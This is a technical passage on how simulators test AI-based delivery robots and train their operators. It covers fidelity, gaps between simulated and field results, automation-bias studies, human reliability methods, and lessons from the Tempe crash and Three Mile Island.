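*A Graded Approach to Simulators* (Gideon and Boring, 2023) distinguishes physical fidelity, which is how closely a simulator looks like the real equipment, from functional fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like it. The paper is about nuclear control rooms, where a simulator may show every panel but model the reactor crudely, or model one turbine very well and leave out the rest. Psychological fidelity is how closely the simulator reproduces the attention, judgement and pressure of the real job. Other researchers divide fidelity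 further, for example into visual, aural and tactile kinds. *Simulators Provide Adequate Training* (Bessey, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) notes that the field has no agreed vocabulary.

Physical fidelity matters most when a simulator produces pictures, but the recogniser's response to them measures it better than a person's opinion does. According to the Department of Defense, learned models can be sensitive to features of the data that are irrelevant to people. Nagy identifies unrealistic background noise in synthetic training data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment, and few people would notice that noise in the pictures.

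Joint tests need mainly functional fidelity, because their results depend on how fast the robot walks, how long commands take and what the recogniser gets wrong. Training depends heavily on psychological fidelity. An operator can practise the real task on a laptop by having four seconds to choose between two similar faces, but even a perfect copy of the control station doesn't provide that practice if every match in the exercise is correct.

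### Deriving the requirement from a hazard

Engineers can write a testable requirement for a simulator by listing, for each hazard, the cues that people respond to, the delays that affect the outcome, and the AI errors that lead to the hazard. A requirement that the simulator be "highly realistic" is too vague to test. The table lists the cues, delays and errors for delivery to the wrong recipient, using the faults found in the "abort delivery" analysis.

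| Fault | Cues | Delays | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sends no abort | The live picture at its real sharpness, beside the recipient's photograph | 13.3 seconds from selection to arrival | Confident matches to close lookalikes, including in rain and winter coats |
| The operator aborts a correct delivery | Pictures from two robots, with both alerts at once | The wait for the second picture while the operator examines the first | One right match and one wrong match at the same moment |
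| The abort arrives too late | The alert when the recogniser takes over, and the time left | Two seconds on the radio link, rising to nine during picture transfers | Selection of a stranger at 20 m, and sometimes closer |
| The abort ends too soon | The robot's posture and status after it stops | The pause before it resumes | A second match to the same stranger |
| The robot does not carry out the abort | Arms still holding out the package after the legs stop | A lost or late message | None, because the fault is in the radio or the controller |

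None of the listed faults depends on the shape of the operator's desk, the sound of the robot's motors or the buildings behind the robot, so the simulator can leave these out to save money unless they matter for another hazard.

Engineers can derive the simulator's tolerances from the same analysis. An abort takes 14 seconds and the robot arrives after 13.3, so the operator is 0.7 seconds too late. If the simulator leaves out the two-second radio delay, the abort takes 12 seconds and the operator appears to succeed. If the simulated robot walks 5 per cent too slowly, at 1.425 m/s, it arrives after 14.04 seconds and the operator again appears to succeed. The simulator's combined timing error therefore has to be well below 0.7 seconds.

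The faces must also be hard enough to tell apart. If the simulated strangers look less like the recipient than real lookalikes do, an operator may need three seconds to examine the picture instead of six, which would hide the problem just as well as leaving out the radio delay. Nuclear analysts treat a task as certain to fail if it takes longer than the time available (Boring, Lew and colleagues, 2024, *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*). Under that rule, a small timing error in a simulator can make a task that is certain to fail appear to succeed.

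Reproducing the AI's errors is harder. The Department of Defense says the highest-fidelity simulations run the system's actual software in real time, and that a simulation may miss important failures unless it runs that software on the intended operating system and processors. To run it, the government must have bought the rights to the software. Even then, the recogniser may make different mistakes on artificial pictures than on real ones.

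Testers could instead replay recordings of real encounters in which the recogniser chose the wrong person. However, a recording does not respond to commands, so if the operator stops the robot, the recorded stranger keeps getting closer. Testers can use recordings to check whether operators notice a wrong match, but testing the whole abort requires images that change with the robot's movement.

### Hazards that the simulator introduces

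Task 206 allows analysts to treat a training simulator as support equipment, so they should examine it for hazards like any other tool. Bessey and colleagues call the danger "negative training", in which trainees pick up inaccuracies or bad habits from the simulator and take them into the real job.

If the programmers script the simulated recogniser so that every match is correct, an operator who completes 500 practice deliveries without seeing a mistake has good reason to stop checking. Using the true error rate would not help if the recogniser is very accurate. At one wrong match in 100,000 deliveries, an operator has about a half a per cent chance of seeing one in 500. Trainers therefore have to add errors, but if half of all practice matches are wrong, operators may become so suspicious that they abort correct deliveries.

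Other hazards come from differences between the simulator and the robot that seem convenient. If the simulated robot stops as soon as someone presses "abort", operators learn to wait longer than is safe with the real one. If the depot loads a new recogniser every month but updates the simulator once a year, operators practise on mistakes that the robots no longer make. Analysts can enter each hazard in the operating and support worksheet with a requirement, such as blocking a training session when the simulator and the robots have different software versions.

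Greater realism can create a hazard. If the practice screen is identical to the real one, an operator might mistake a live robot for a simulated one and let it approach a stranger to see what happens. A label saying "training" would be a weak safeguard. Separate workstations for practice would reduce the risk of both this mistake and the reverse, in which a practice command moves a real robot. A simulator with no connection to the robots' radio would prevent at least the second mistake.

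### Synthetic pictures and their limits

Aircraft manufacturers, like the robots' developers, have few pictures of the dangerous conditions that matter most. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures from a commercial flight simulator could make up for the shortage. Airbus, whose engineers took part, had real pictures of runways taken from an aircraft. The team trained the same kind of network on different sets of pictures, then tested each version on 200 real daytime pictures and 200 real night pictures from eight airports that did not appear in any training set. No training set contained real night pictures.

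The scores below are average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding the runways, avoiding false detections and drawing the box in the right place.

| Training pictures | Real daytime test | Real night test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real daytime pictures | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated pictures, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets combined | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Simulated night pictures nearly tripled the night score, although the network had not been trained on any real pictures of runways at night. The night score for the combined set was still 23 points below the daytime score. The real training set was small and repetitive, and the network had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so in other projects simulated pictures may help less, or do worse on their own. The study also doesn't establish how well the network would have done if it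 had been trained on real night pictures.

Chigot and colleagues could measure the remaining weakness only because they tested on real night pictures. The robots' developers could likewise train on synthetic rain, but they would need to test in real rain to find out whether the training had worked. For example, a tool that draws falling rain but leaves the camera lens dry could produce thousands of rainy pictures without ever showing the water on the lens that an operator faces when driving manually in a storm.

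Different tools also draw the same scene differently. For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 runway pictures with three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The same coordinates could land in slightly different places in each tool, and an offset of a few metres at a runway corner made the automatic label unusable, so the team had to correct the runway positions separately for each tool. The virtual globes could not show clouds or changing weather and had limited support for night scenes, so the team restricted the whole data set to good weather to keep the sources comparable. Bougacha and colleagues consider simulated data alone inadequate for training and validating navigation systems at complex airports. Using several simulators makes the pictures more varied but cannot add a condition that all of them leave out.

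### Comparing simulated and real results

Suppose the recogniser chooses correctly in 97 per cent of simulated encounters. Testers then run 200 encounters on real streets, with harmless packages and volunteers, and it chooses correctly in 176, or 88 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the field rate is 0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200), or about 83.5 to 92.5 per cent. The simulated score is well above this range, so the simulator overstates performance. The nine-point difference means the recogniser makes four times as many errors in the field as in simulation, 12 per 100 encounters instead of three.

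The two overall scores do not show whether the simulator reproduces the errors that occurred on the street. To check this, testers need to recreate each of the 200 street encounters in the simulator, with the same distance, weather, clothing and positions, and compare the results for each matched pair. The counts below are invented to fit the two scores.

| | Right in the field | Wrong in the field | Total |
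|---|---|---|---|
| Right in simulation | 172 | 22 | 194 |
| Wrong in simulation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The simulator reproduced only two of the 24 real errors. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call cases like the other 22 "false confidence", because the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. The four cases that failed only in simulation are "false alarms", which waste engineers' time but are less likely to hurt anyone. The researchers recommend reporting the full table, because a system could get the same score in simulation as in the field and still fail on entirely different cases.

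Engineers can also use the 22 missed errors as the best evidence of what to improve in the simulator. If most of them happened in rain, engineers should work on the simulated rain. If they occurred across all conditions, the fault may be in something common to every picture, such as the camera noise. After making changes, the engineers need a new set of field encounters for the next check.

Testers could keep the simulator as it is and subtract nine points from every score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a more careful version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which combines a few paired trials with many run only in simulation. In its simplest form, the method adds the average difference in the pairs (real minus simulated) to the average score from the large simulated set. If 10,000 more simulated encounters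 gave 96 per cent, the estimate for the field would be 96 − 9 = 87 per cent.

How much this helps depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree in the paired table. With the counts above, the margin of error is about 4.9 points, slightly worse than the 4.5 points from the field trials alone, so the 10,000 simulated encounters have not improved the estimate's precision. If the simulator had reproduced 20 of the 24 real errors and added four false ones, the margin would have been about three points. The correction applies only to the mix of conditions in the paired trials.

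### Measured gaps in driving and robotics

Tests on a model car provide the most direct evidence that simulators can mislead in both directions. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a digital copy of the car and its indoor track, then ran matched tests in four ways. In pure simulation, everything was virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, with virtual obstacles drawn into the picture. The fourth set of tests was entirely real.

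The tests covered two driving systems. The modular system finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. In the end-to-end system, one network turns camera pictures directly into driving commands. The table shows how many runs ended with the car crashing or leaving its lane.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
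| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, simulation wrongly indicated that the modular system would be safe and that the end-to-end system would perform very poorly. In the unfamiliar room, it overestimated the end-to-end system. Because the errors went in both directions, a programme could not have corrected them by adding a fixed safety margin.

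To find the cause, the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer had to detect them. It then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, which points to perception as the source of the failures. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent farther than the real one under the same throttle commands, but this had less effect on the outcome.

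With numbers this small, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the modular system had the same failure rate in both settings. The track was simple and the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, and Lambertenghi and colleagues expect gaps of a different size with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators. Mixed reality would still suit the delivery robots well. A real robot could walk on a closed course while software added lookalikes to its camera images, so the operator would experience the real radio delay without putting any strangers in danger.

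Studies of robot arms report much closer agreement. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compared 22 combinations of robot and task, with the same number of trials in simulation and reality. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a simulator that had learned from data to test eight control policies (the programs that decide how a robot moves). The results had a correlation of 0.99 with a real-world leaderboard of the same policies. Reproducing the whole comparison took about 100 hours on one type of advanced processor.

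High correlation between simulated and field scores is good evidence for choosing between policies, but weaker evidence for safety. Suppose three recognisers score 97, 95 and 93 per cent in simulation and 88, 80 and 72 per cent in the field. The correlation is 1, yet the simulator overstates the weakest recogniser's score by 21 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a milder case, with strong correlations on four tasks but slightly higher scores in simulation. The 20 starting positions for each task also came from the range the simulator had learned from, so the result is little evidence of how faithful it would be in unfamiliar situations.

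*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation can also be unstable when the policies have similar success rates. The paper adds a measure of whether the ranking is right and another that penalises wrong rankings more heavily when the real difference is large. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses a similar penalty in six paired settings, with 20 real runs for each policy in each setting. A success rate from 20 runs can have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, so the real results researchers check a simulator against may be imprecise.

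Results transfer from simulation to reality less well for some tasks than for others. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.84 overall. On one task the robot succeeded every time in reality and 80 per cent of the time in simulation, and it moved differently in each. Simulated robots often recovered from a mistake by trying again, but this did not work for precise tasks where a failed attempt left the object in an unfamiliar state, such as glasses with folded legs. *AutoEval* (2025) found that differences between simulation and reality affected some policies more than others and changed their ranking. It also notes that cloth and liquids are difficult to simulate well enough for reliable tests.

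Almost none of this research includes an operator. Of the 235 studies of automated driving that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception and only one compared how people behaved in a simulator and in a real vehicle. Developers therefore have much more evidence about whether a recogniser responds to simulated images as it does to real ones than about whether an operator responds to a simulated emergency as to a real one.

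### Rating simulators that people use

Bessey and colleagues developed a way to ask operators where a training simulator falls short. Experts first select the training tasks the simulator should support. Operators rate each task from "very poor" to "very good", and for any rated "marginal" or lower, they choose a cause from a list and explain the problem in writing. They can also report that a feature does not exist or that they have never used it, which may reveal gaps in their training.

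The team tried the method with 28 Air National Guard operators of a command-and-control system, in two groups with different duties. The operators rated about 40 tasks, both on their own simulator and when it was linked to others. On the stand-alone simulator, four tasks averaged "marginal" in one group, and 14 averaged "marginal" or worse in the other. Ratings were slightly higher when the simulators were linked, but the differences were not statistically significant.

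Many complaints were about the scenarios rather than the equipment. Operators wanted more variety, more complexity and more advanced adversaries. They also said the simulators gave poor practice with degraded communications and equipment. Simulated radio was clearer than real radio, and one operator reported that the system could not simulate jamming. A simulator for the delivery robots would have a similar fault if the camera were always clean and the radio delay were always two seconds.

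The ratings are opinions, and Bessey and colleagues did not compare them with how well the operators performed. Agreement between raters was only moderate for most comparisons. Operators also cannot report that a simulator omits an AI error if they have never met that error in service. The programme could reduce this weakness by drawing the tasks to be rated from the hazard analysis, so that operators have to consider, for example, whether the simulator lets them practise rejecting a lookalike in rain.

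Nuclear researchers start from the purpose of the study and choose the simulator to fit it. Gideon and Boring describe five types:

- A replica simulator copies a particular control room in full.
- A generic simulator behaves realistically but represents a class of plants.
- An eclectic simulator resembles a particular control room and adds features that the real one lacks.
- A part-task simulator covers one job or subsystem in depth.
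- A basic principles simulator shows how the main systems work, with little detail.

Simple simulators are recommended early in a design, when changes are cheap and researchers mostly want to learn what confuses people. Full-scope simulators come later, for the final validation with operators.

### Whether higher fidelity is worth its cost

The argument for spending more on a simulator is that a simple one might leave out something important. The Department of Defense warns that simulated behaviour can be inaccurate if the simulation lacks an unknown feature of the real environment, and considers this particularly dangerous for machine learning. Engineers cannot judge whether leaving out a feature is harmless if they do not know whether the recogniser depends on it. In the model-car tests, adding real sensor data changed the results completely on some courses.

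But high-fidelity simulators are expensive to build, slow to run and hard to validate. Boring and colleagues explain that nuclear plants' full-scope simulators can be unavailable to researchers because they are busy with compulsory training, and that regulations make them difficult to modify for experiments. Gideon and Boring point out that licensed operators are also scarce, yet measuring rare errors takes a very large number of runs.

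Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho therefore developed Rancor, a simplified, game-like reactor simulator that students can learn to use. Researchers have collected data from 36 students and 36 professional operators on Rancor and another simplified simulator. According to Boring and colleagues, novices with enough training on a reduced-scope simulator were as suitable as operators for evaluating whether controls were easy to use. The novices still performed differently from operators and might not understand the significance of their actions in a real plant, so the result does not show that a reactor operator could train on Rancor alone.

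The training research that Bessey and colleagues cite supports the same limited conclusion, that the fidelity a trainee needs depends on the task. A robot operator could probably learn to compare two faces using pairs of photographs on a tablet. Learning to abort in time also requires simulating the radio delay and the robot's approach, but it doesn't require a copy of the control station.

A simple simulator can be an advantage in testing AI. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) tests robots in many simple, automatically generated scenes instead of a few close copies of real rooms. It argues that small differences between a copy and the real room can mislead developers who keep adjusting a robot to raise its simulated score, and that a large variety of scenes makes it harder to tune the robot to the test. This helps developers improve a robot, but the score does not estimate how often the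 robot will fail on a particular street.

As a compromise, the Department of Defense suggests building several simulations of increasing fidelity and using the more detailed ones to check the assumptions of the simpler ones. It adds that the fidelity needed depends on the system's design. If a conventional monitor can overrule the AI, engineers may be able to simulate the monitor in detail and the AI more roughly. For the robots, this would mean modelling the package lock and passcode exactly, because they would prevent a wrong delivery even when the recogniser made a mistake the simulator had missed.

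A programme with a limited budget could run most of its practice sessions on a simple simulator with accurate delays and recorded AI errors, and save the real robot and mixed reality for a smaller number of joint tests. It would also need money to repeat the comparison between the simulator and the field. A new recogniser may respond differently to the same artificial pictures, so the programme would have to repeat the paired picture tests after an update. It would need to measure the radio delay again only if the radio or the traffic on it changed.

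## How reliably operators catch AI errors, and what training changes

A joint test measures how often operators catch a wrong match. Experiments in other fields suggest that operators will miss many, because people tend to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes its two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

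The delivery robots' operator could make an error of omission or commission. The screen might sound an alert whenever the recogniser's confidence is low. If the recogniser confidently picks a stranger, no alert sounds, and an operator who looks up only for alerts makes an error of omission by missing the mistake. If the screen recommends release and the operator agrees without looking at the recipient's photograph, the operator makes an error of commission.

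A reliable machine can make both errors more likely, because its operator learns that checking is usually wasted effort. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95 per cent accurate may do the most harm after its users have learned this.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Researchers can measure errors of commission by planting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

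| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in Dratsch's study, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a benefit from experience. In its simulation with 20 residents, a higher level of radiology training cut the odds of automation bias to about a tenth, though the sample was small and the residents read descriptions instead of images. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, an error rate few hospitals would accept in a product, so its figures are better evidence of how people respond to bad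 advice than of how often they would receive it.

A more recent experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used an AI's own mistakes. It asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

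The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right stayed right in 31 of 48 cases, or 65 per cent. A safety analyst needs this narrower figure, which depended heavily on the citations.

| How the physician judged the citations | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
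|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Trusting an answer that looked well supported was reasonable, because the AI was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and 66 per cent of the others. Apparent support helped physicians correct their own mistakes but also led them to accept the AI's. The 35 per cent figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder.

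Explanations may not be enough for operators to catch AI errors. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

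Other studies report much smaller effects, partly because they divide by a different total. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathologists, adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI help to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue. Wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25 per cent threshold in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while correct advice repaired a wrong estimate in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

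Both percentages are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and people follow half of its mistakes. The harm rate is then 1 per cent of all cases, even though people missed 50 per cent of the errors. A programme that used the 1 per cent as the operator's miss rate would overstate the risk reduction from this safeguard fiftyfold.

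Asking operators what they would do cannot replace testing them. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

### The simulated formaldehyde plant

Control rooms differ from clinics because operators act on a process that keeps changing. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested decision support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87.

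| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The AI detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps suited to the situation. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), by the same team, describes the design as a combination of reinforcement learning and a Bayesian network, a model that weighs uncertain evidence. Each participant faced three emergencies: a failed pressure controller on a tank, a failed nitrogen supply, and a failed temperature controller that could overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

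Comparing groups 3 and 4 is the fairest test of the AI because they differed only in whether they had it. In the two simpler emergencies, group 4 reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms. Error rates did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

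Ranking the alarms by priority, which needs no AI, was the only change that coincided with a significantly lower error rate in the alarm flood. But Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, so one or two would probably appear significant by chance, possibly including this one.

The experiment did not include deliberately wrong AI advice, so it measures the benefit of the AI rather than the operators' ability to catch its errors. The team's observations in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) suggest that too little reliance can also be a problem. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at once, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Training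 that only warned people against trusting the AI could make this worse.

### What a missed error does to a safety claim

Automation bias is one reason the operator's errors may not be independent of the recogniser's. If the recogniser picks the wrong person once in 100 missions and the operator independently misses one in ten of these errors, one mission in 1,000 ends in a wrong delivery. If a display showing high confidence makes the operator miss half of them, the rate rises to one in 200.

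Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often people will fail at a task. One of its oldest methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), dates from 1983 and comes from nuclear power. In THERP, dependence is how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Analysts choose one of five levels of dependence and apply that level's formula to p, the chance of the second failure by itself. The last two columns show the results for the robots, with p at 10 per cent.

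| Dependence | Chance of the second failure, given the first | Operator misses a wrong match | Wrong deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 55% | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

An operator who misses one error in two is therefore close to high dependence. The formulas can also guide spending by showing how much each change would reduce wrong deliveries. If training cut p from 10 to 1 per cent and dependence stayed high, wrong deliveries would fall only from one in 182 to one in 198. Reducing dependence from high to low, for example by having the operator compare the faces before seeing the recogniser's match, would cut them to one in 690 even if p stayed at 10 per cent.

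These figures are doubtful for AI. THERP's levels describe how one human action affects another, by the same person or a colleague, so applying them to a machine and its operator stretches them beyond that use. The fractions in the formulas are conventions rather than measurements of a particular job, and the analyst chooses the level by judgement. A single level may also be wrong for most cases. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up a right answer in 8 per cent of cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's mistake and in 65 per cent where one did. For the robots, one delivery in 1,250 would be wrong at the lower miss rate and about one in 150 at the higher.

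Newer methods are meant to model causes rather than rely on general levels. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, apply one, Phoenix, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. They list the tasks the crew had to complete and the ways the crew could fail to gather information, decide or act. They then adjust a base probability for the conditions. For example, high stress and degraded attention raise the chance of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

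One crash cannot confirm a probability that small, and the software involved was not a learned function. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave defining AI failure modes and estimating the probabilities of AI errors to future work. A programme can use their method to find causes it has overlooked, but it should take the operator's miss rate from tests with its own recogniser.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and employed the operator in the driver's seat. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

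| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman, with the car travelling at about 45 mph |
| 5.6 to 0 seconds | The system tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking towards a mobile phone, looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |
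| Impact | The car struck her at 39 mph |

When the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its designers allowed its brakes to handle. They had ruled out using emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash and relied on the operator to step in. At 45 mph a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. An alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 60 metres to stop. The operator might not have been able to see the woman as early as the sensors did, but the system detected her early enough for a warning to be useful.

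The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because the operator was distracted by the phone. It also found that Uber's group had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were that the impaired pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient.

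The investigators ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the driving system as factors, so more training on how the system worked would have been a weak remedy. The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes on a route the car had already driven once that night, and nothing in the design compensated for a lapse of attention. The operator, a safeguard of the lowest class in the order of precedence, was doing a job that needed an engineered safeguard.

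In an earlier case, in 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the classifications, and training that put too little emphasis on checking them independently. The two cases need different remedies. A crew that doesn't know how to check a classification needs instruction and practice, while a driver who knows how to watch the road but stops doing so needs a different task or a car that can brake on its own.

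### What the analysis should require operators to practise

Task 206, the operating and support hazard analysis, requires a list of training needs. An entry such as "train operators on the AI" is too vague to teach or audit. The list below covers the delivery robots and includes an exercise and a measure for each training subject.

| Subject | What operators must learn | Exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
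| Limits of the AI | The recogniser errs more often in rain and with winter coats | Predict whether it will be right about a picture, then see the answer | Correct predictions in each kind of weather |
| Errors without an alert | A confident match can be wrong | Supervise two robots, one of which silently selects a stranger | Share of wrong matches missed |
| Wrong advice | A recommendation to release is not evidence of identity | Reject lookalikes that the screen recommends | Share of wrong recommendations followed |
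| Taking over | Who has control, what the robot is doing and how to hand it back | Take control among dummy pedestrians, then return it with the package locked | Late or incomplete transfers |
| Reporting | An error caught in time still matters | Report each planted error after the exercise | Share of caught errors reported |

Taking over control deserves its own training exercise because the transfer can fail even when the person and the machine are competent. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used STPA to examine transfers of control between AI and reactor operators. In their unsafe scenarios, operators take over before they understand the state of the reactor, start a takeover without finishing it, or hand control back while warning signs remain. Possible causes include too much or too little trust, and training that leaves operators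 unable to interpret the signs. The paper also cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, in which staff did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

Reporting matters because a caught error leaves no damage that would reveal it to the developers. If operators stop nine in ten of the recogniser's wrong matches and report none of them, the developers learn of only the remaining tenth.

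*Lessons Learnt* advises retraining operators after each update, especially when the terms on the screen change, because people with an outdated understanding of the system make mistakes. The robots' developers may release a new model every month, and full retraining each time would be expensive, so a programme could scale the retraining to the change. A briefing may be enough if the new model makes the same kinds of error as the old one and the screen is the same. Operators need new practice if the errors have changed, the display is different or control passes at a different moment.

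Operators still need practice with a new model even if it makes fewer errors on average. The new recogniser described earlier makes fewer wrong deliveries overall than the old one, but almost five times as many in rain. Operators who learned from the old model that weather made no difference would trust the new one too much in rain. They should therefore practise with its rain errors before a technician loads the new model.

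Between training courses, supervisors can plant a wrong match during a delivery, using a harmless package and a volunteer, and record whether the operator stops it. If operators catch all 30 planted errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on their miss rate is about 10 per cent, which just supports the claim that they miss no more than one in ten. The planted errors must resemble the recogniser's real errors, and operators must not be able to tell when they are being tested.

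### What nuclear plants changed after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell. The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

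The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' training simulator could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure. The operators had practised emergencies, but never with the misleading combination they faced that morning.

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year to raise standards, including training standards. Over the next decade, plants acquired simulators of their own control rooms and used them to practise a wider range of failures. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its licensing rules to make simulators a regular part of operators' tests. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out which component had failed.

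The same approach would suit the robots' operators. A procedure could require them to abort whenever the live picture and the photograph differ, whether or not they know why the recogniser chose that person. But the nuclear reforms do not isolate the effect of training, because plants improved their equipment in the same years. For example, regulators required a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, so operators no longer had to infer its position from a misleading light.

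### How much training helps, and for how long

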